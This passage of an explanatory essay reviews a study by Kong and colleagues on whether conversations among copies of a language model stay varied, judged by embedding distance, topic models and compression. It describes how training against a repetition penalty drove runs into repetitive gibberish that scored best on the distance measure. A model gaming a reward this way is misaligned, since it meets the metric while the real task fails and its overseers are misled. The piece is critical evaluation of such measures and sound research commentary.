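Apart from that penalty, nothing in the training rewarded sensible replies. Suppose a sensible reply has a similarity of 0.6 to the recent messages and 0.5 to the start, while a string of gibberish has a similarity of 0.1 to both. With natural logarithms, the reply scores −0.85 and the gibberish scores −0.11, so training favours the gibberish.

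This was the most successful intervention by the researchers' measures. It raised the distance between runs by 0.259, and no other intervention raised it significantly. It also raised the distance from the start by 0.403. But the transcripts had decayed into repetitive, often meaningless text. One run repeated "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code and names such as "walmart" and "vegas". Another kept returning to the word "mathematical" and to sequences of letters from the alphabet.

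Most of the movement within runs happened early. When Kong and colleagues measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first, the gain shrank from 0.403 to 0.094 and was no longer significant. This fits the idea that gibberish is far from sensible text but close to other gibberish of the same kind.

The same idea can explain why the two kinds of nonsense had opposite effects on the distance between runs. High temperature scattered words from the whole vocabulary in every run, so the averages of long documents from different runs could be similar. Training gave each run its own repeated fragments, and averaging does not remove those differences.

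It is less obvious why a reward that penalised repetition produced so much of it. This may be because the program compared each candidate only with five others written at the same moment. Even when all six were variations on "next step", training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

The early halt in vocabulary growth would have been a warning sign in the trained runs. At temperature 2, vocabulary size would have been misleading, because it grew enormously while the text became incoherent. Reading the transcripts exposed both failures.

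Separate groups can also diverge for good reasons. Price and colleagues (2026) tracked names that AI agents coined in about 2.56 million messages in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*. Few names caught on, and many of those that spread quickly through a simulated town referred to tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, independent populations settled on different names. A useful local vocabulary could increase the embedding distance between groups, and so could nonsense repeated within one run.

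### What a low distance can show

Kong and colleagues ask whether a finite system can sustain genuine creativity by working on its own outputs, and conclude that the evidence suggests the systems they tested cannot. Nobody would call the trained runs creative, so they don't refute this conclusion. But they show that a higher distance would not have been evidence of creativity, which makes it harder to treat a low distance as evidence of a lack of creativity.

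One prompt asked the three copies to brainstorm AI research, with one proposing ideas, one criticising them and one keeping separate lines of thought going. With this prompt, the distance between runs fell significantly in three of the four models, by about 0.2 in each. Giving every run the same subject would bring their embeddings closer even if the ideas were better and more varied than those in an aimless chat.

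The evidence that the other interventions failed is also weaker than it looks, because most comparisons had only three runs on each side. When Phi-4's conversations ran in AutoGen, a different program for connecting models, the distance from the start rose by 0.200, more than the average distance in ordinary runs. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

Kong and colleagues checked their distances by having two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate the similarity of 200 pairs of ten-round documents without seeing the distances. The ratings correlated with distance at −0.86 and −0.72, so the measure tracked meaning well in ordinary conversations. The check did not include the gibberish. It also drew its pairs from all 15 ordinary runs pooled together, and only about 7% of the possible pairs come from the same run. Perhaps 13 of the 200 pairs therefore compared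 documents within a run, as the distance from the start does.

The best evidence that the conversations narrowed comes from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. The researchers fitted it to the ordinary runs. The effective number of topics in a ten-round document fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and it fell in all 60 versions of the analysis. Later text also became easier to compress when the compression program could use the run's earlier text, which suggests more repetition. These results make it likely that the conversations did narrow. They don't show whether the remaining topics contained good ideas, and Kong and colleagues say they did not test whether such systems produce new knowledge.

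No direct reply to the study seems to have appeared, but findings from related work are mixed. Chen, Tong and colleagues found in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that stronger, highly aligned models brought diminishing gains in diversity when groups of models generated ideas. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated itself, the debates separated into regions of embedding space characteristic of that model. Vocabulary became less varied while the debates drifted from their opening topics, unlike in the longer conversations.

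Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case from Anthropic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Such a conversation could end far from its start and so score well on Kong and colleagues' distance measure, even though nearly every conversation moved toward the same kind of ending.
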